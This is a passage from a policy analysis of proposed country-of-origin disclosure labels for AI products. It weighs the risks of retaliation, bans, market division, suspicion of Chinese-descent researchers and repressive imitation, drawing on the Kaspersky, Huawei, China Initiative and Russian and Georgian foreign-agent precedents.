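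Beijing could do more harm by withholding its own models. In mid-2026, the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced systems. Reuters reported the talks in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). They took place months before the disclosure plan became public, and officials were worried about protecting Chinese technology and about American hacking tools. Nobody has shown that a label would make such limits more likely.

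American companies have more to lose than Chinese ones if other countries also adopt origin labels. They sell to users almost everywhere, so if every government labeled foreign AI, far more users would see the label "American" than "Chinese".

### From labels to bans

Critics of disclosure worry that notices would give Congress a list of companies to pursue. Something similar has already happened to Anysphere, which confirmed in March 2026 that it had built Composer 2 on a Chinese model. On 29 April, two House chairmen announced that they were investigating Anysphere and Airbnb, which they said had built products on "Chinese Communist AI models" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). A company that expects an investigation has a reason to post a vague notice or hide its supplier more carefully.

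American restrictions on foreign software have also grown in stages. In 2017, the Department of Homeland Security told federal agencies to remove antivirus products made by the Russian company Kaspersky. That directive led to a 2018 law that created a standing process for such orders, as Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains. In 2024, the Commerce Department banned sales of Kaspersky's software to everyone in the United States. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security used the 2018 law to ban DeepSeek from civilian agencies. Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek's models, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), as they could still use Kaspersky's software after the 2017 directive.

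Labels played no part in that sequence, however, and bans also came first with Chinese AI. Texas, New York and Virginia had restricted DeepSeek on government devices by February 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). That summer, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese open models, but colleagues who feared harming innovation blocked them, according to an Axios report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Reported US Push Against Chinese AI Reflects Anxiety* (2026). Disclosure rules may therefore follow a failed attempt at a ban, or may equally become the compromise that prevents one, since a ban has powerful opponents. China Daily reports that nearly 200 American start-ups asked Washington not to cut off Chinese open-source models.

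### What early disclosure would have done about Huawei

The House chairmen's comparison with Huawei and ZTE supports early disclosure in one respect. The House intelligence committee issued its warning in 2012, but the Federal Communications Commission did not publish a count of the two companies' equipment in subsidised networks until September 2020. Carriers then estimated that replacing it would cost about $1.8 billion, and Congress eventually provided $5 billion. Regular reports from carriers would have shown officials that the dependence was growing, and they could have budgeted for replacing the equipment.

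In another respect, the comparison counts against labels. The carriers already knew they were buying Huawei equipment, so a website notice would have given them no new information. They kept buying it despite a public warning from Congress because it was cheap.

A company's decision to switch depends on how likely it thinks a ban is. Suppose that it could replace a Chinese model today for $1 million, or in three years, after building more products on it, for $3 million. Waiting is the cheaper choice unless the chance of a ban is above one in three, because:

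1/3 × $3 million = $1 million

Any savings from the cheaper model in the meantime make waiting even more attractive. A disclosure rule doesn't change either replacement cost, but it may convince the company that a ban is coming. If disclosure works this way, Beijing has good reason to distrust it, even if officials word the notice mildly.

Since even DoorDash's hardest replacement would take at most six months, the savings from acting early are probably smaller than they were with Huawei. Those savings could grow as companies build more of their systems around particular models.

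### Separate national markets

The American and Chinese AI markets are still closely connected. Every week since early February 2026, Chinese models have handled more than 30 percent of the text that American companies process through OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, and in one week they handled as much as 46 percent (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, citing CNBC). OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, so the share across all American companies is probably lower.

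Restrictions on access are dividing this market more than labels could. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government later lifted the controls on Fable, the model for general use, but limited the cybersecurity model Mythos to selected American organisations. China has been moving in the same direction. In April, its state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. Hsiao (2026) writes in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* that both countries increasingly treat advanced models as strategic assets.

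Labels could add to the division by changing what customers buy. A hospital group that sees "Chinese base model" in a supplier's documents may refuse the product, and the supplier may build one version for American customers and another for everyone else. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecommunications analyst whom Zhang quotes, thinks Washington is already trying to raise the costs and political risks for American companies that use Chinese models. His examples are procurement bans, rules for defence suppliers and congressional investigations, and a disclosure rule would be a similar measure.

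Labels on every developer could also divide markets by country. Consumers tend to prefer domestic AI for domestic subjects, so labels might lead French customers to buy French models and American customers to buy American ones. The effect would be small for a hotel assistant but perhaps larger for legal or medical services.

### Suspicion of people

The label "Chinese developer" refers to a company, but readers could take "developer" to mean a programmer. Many researchers at American AI companies were born in China, and such labels may lead some readers to doubt these researchers' loyalty. No study has tested whether origin labels have this effect, so the argument relies on what happened when the US government pursued a related policy.

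In 2018, the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and trade secret theft. Prosecutors also charged academics over undisclosed links to China, and several cases collapsed. In January 2022, prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, a year after his arrest. The department ended the initiative the following month, saying it had created a harmful perception of bias. In a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, Yu Xie and colleagues found that 72 percent didn't feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. The people most worried were probably the most likely to answer, so the true shares may be lower.

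A label carries no threat of prosecution, so it would probably frighten people much less. But a test based on founders' or engineers' nationality would turn suspicion of a government into suspicion of individuals, including people who left China because they disliked its government. The rule could avoid asking about anyone's birthplace by using only the company's legal home and the base model's developer.

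### "Foreign agent" labels in Russia and Georgia

In 2012, Russia began requiring non-profit organisations that received foreign money and engaged in loosely defined "political activity" to register as foreign agents, a term that many Russians associate with spying. After 2017 the rules spread to media, and then to individuals. A law that took effect in December 2022 made a finding of "foreign influence" enough, even without foreign money. It also barred foreign agents from teaching in state schools or organising public events.

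From 2020, Russia required labelled outlets to place a 24-word notice on everything they published, in letters twice the size of the text. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty refused. Courts fined it millions of dollars, the authorities began bankruptcy proceedings against its Russian branch, and it suspended its Moscow operations in March 2022. VTimes, a business news site, closed in June 2021, about a month after receiving the label, because the label scared off partners. Meduza, an independent news site based in Latvia, lost most of its advertisers within days of receiving the label in April 2021. It survived because tens of thousands of readers began donating.

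Meduza's experience suggests that the label drove away businesses much faster than readers. Companies feared being associated with a labelled outlet, and American officials hope for the same reaction when they name companies that use Chinese models. Evidence about readers' opinions is thinner. When the Levada Center, an independent pollster labelled since 2016, asked Russians about the law in 2021, they were fairly evenly split between seeing it as protection from Western influence and as pressure on independent organisations. Nobody can separate the label's effect on readership from the effects of fines and website blocking.

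Georgia's parliament passed a law on "foreign influence" in May 2024 despite huge protests. Non-profits and media with more than a fifth of their income from abroad had to join a public register as organisations "pursuing the interests of a foreign power". Most refused, so the label had little chance of influencing audiences. In 2025, parliament added a harsher law with prison terms of up to five years and barred broadcasters from taking foreign funding. The dispute also damaged Georgia's foreign relations. EU leaders said in June 2024 that the government's course had in effect halted the country's progress towards membership.

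Both governments defended their laws against Western critics by pointing to the American Foreign Agents Registration Act. The resemblance was superficial, since the American law depends on acting at a foreign principal's direction or request, and receiving foreign money isn't enough.

A neutral origin label differs from these laws in what it describes and in its consequences. "Built on a model from Alibaba" is a fact about a product that a company can check, and the label would apply equally to supporters and critics of the government. The Russian label describes the loyalty of a person or an outlet, officials decide who gets it, and those who get it lose income and rights. Covering every country would help, but it wouldn't be enough, because a government could require a notice on all foreign AI and then inspect only independent newspapers. An editor who used an American model to translate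 interviews might have to print "produced with foreign technology" above her reporting. No government has done this with AI, but in about ten years Russia's law went from covering funded organisations to covering almost anybody.

### Countries between the two suppliers

Outside the United States and China, users in most countries would see a foreign label on almost every leading assistant. These users mainly need to know which government could read their messages and which could cut off their service. Knowing the developer's country answers these questions only in part. When Anthropic switched off its models in June because of a US government order, its customers in Europe and Asia lost access. The Chinese government could not cut off a hospital in Jakarta in the same way if the hospital ran a downloaded copy of Qwen, although the hospital might stop receiving new versions.

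CNAS argues that Chinese AI creates dependence in emerging and advanced economies alike. The June episode shows that American AI can do the same.

Governments in these countries have treated the two suppliers in different ways:

- **Italy** acted on conduct. Its data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and moved against DeepSeek in January 2025, both times over the handling of personal data.
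- **South Korea** restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 because of worries about data collection. It is also paying for Korean models, and in January 2026 it dropped the internet company Naver from that competition, partly because Naver had used a component from Qwen.
- **Singapore**'s national AI programme, which had earlier built on American models, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model based on Qwen in 2025.
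- **Malaysia** found itself caught between the two. In May 2025, a deputy minister announced a national AI system using Huawei chips and DeepSeek, and her office withdrew the remarks within days.

Singapore's model would be tagged Singaporean if the tag named only the developer's country, and Chinese if it named only the base model's country. The Naver case suggests that some governments care a great deal about this difference when they fund a domestic model.

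American pressure could make an adversary list hard for other countries to ignore. The House committees recommend working with allies on lasting rules. Washington spent years pressing allies to exclude Huawei. In July 2020, after new American sanctions on Huawei's chips, Britain reversed its decision to allow the company a limited role in its 5G networks. If the United States asked allies to adopt its list of AI developers, a Malaysian label would signal which side Malaysia had taken.

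### Labelling every developer or only named adversaries

The disclosure plan and the September bill in Congress, which would publicise only the risks of Chinese models, both single out China. The alternative is to require every product to name the country its base model comes from, even when that country is the United States.

| Risk | Labels only for named adversaries | Labels for every developer | Evidence |
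|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Supports Beijing's complaint of discrimination and invites a matching list | Leaves less to complain about, though headlines would still single out Chinese models | Matching media labels in 2017 and disclosure demands in 2020 are documented; for AI labels it is conjecture |
| Bans | Produces a ready-made list of users to investigate | Produces the same information among many other entries | Kaspersky's path from a federal ban to a general one is documented; no label has started such a path |
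| Separate markets | Steers buyers away from Chinese models | Could encourage buyers everywhere to prefer domestic models | Access restrictions are documented; the effect of labels is conjecture |
| Suspicion of people | Falls on people of Chinese descent | Probably weaker, because the notice becomes routine | Fear during the China Initiative is documented; a link to labels is conjecture |
| Repressive copies | Offers a precedent for labelling whoever a government calls an adversary | Harder to abuse openly, but selective enforcement remains possible | Russia and Georgia's use of the American precedent is documented; AI versions are conjecture |

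Labelling every developer is the safer choice on four of the five risks, but it may worsen the fifth, separate markets. It would also annoy friendly countries, much as YouTube's funding notices drew criticism for covering the BBC. A French minister might resent a "French" label on Mistral's products less than a "state-funded" one, so a universal rule should probably require only the country of origin.

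American officials also have reason to hesitate over a rule that covers every developer. It would be harder to reconcile with the administration's opposition to regulating AI, and it would label US companies' exports as American. Washington could apply the rule only at home, but other governments might then apply the same rule to ChatGPT. For countries between the United States and China, the inclusion of American products is part of the appeal. Brazil or Indonesia could require every AI service to name its base model's country without declaring either Washington or Beijing an adversary.
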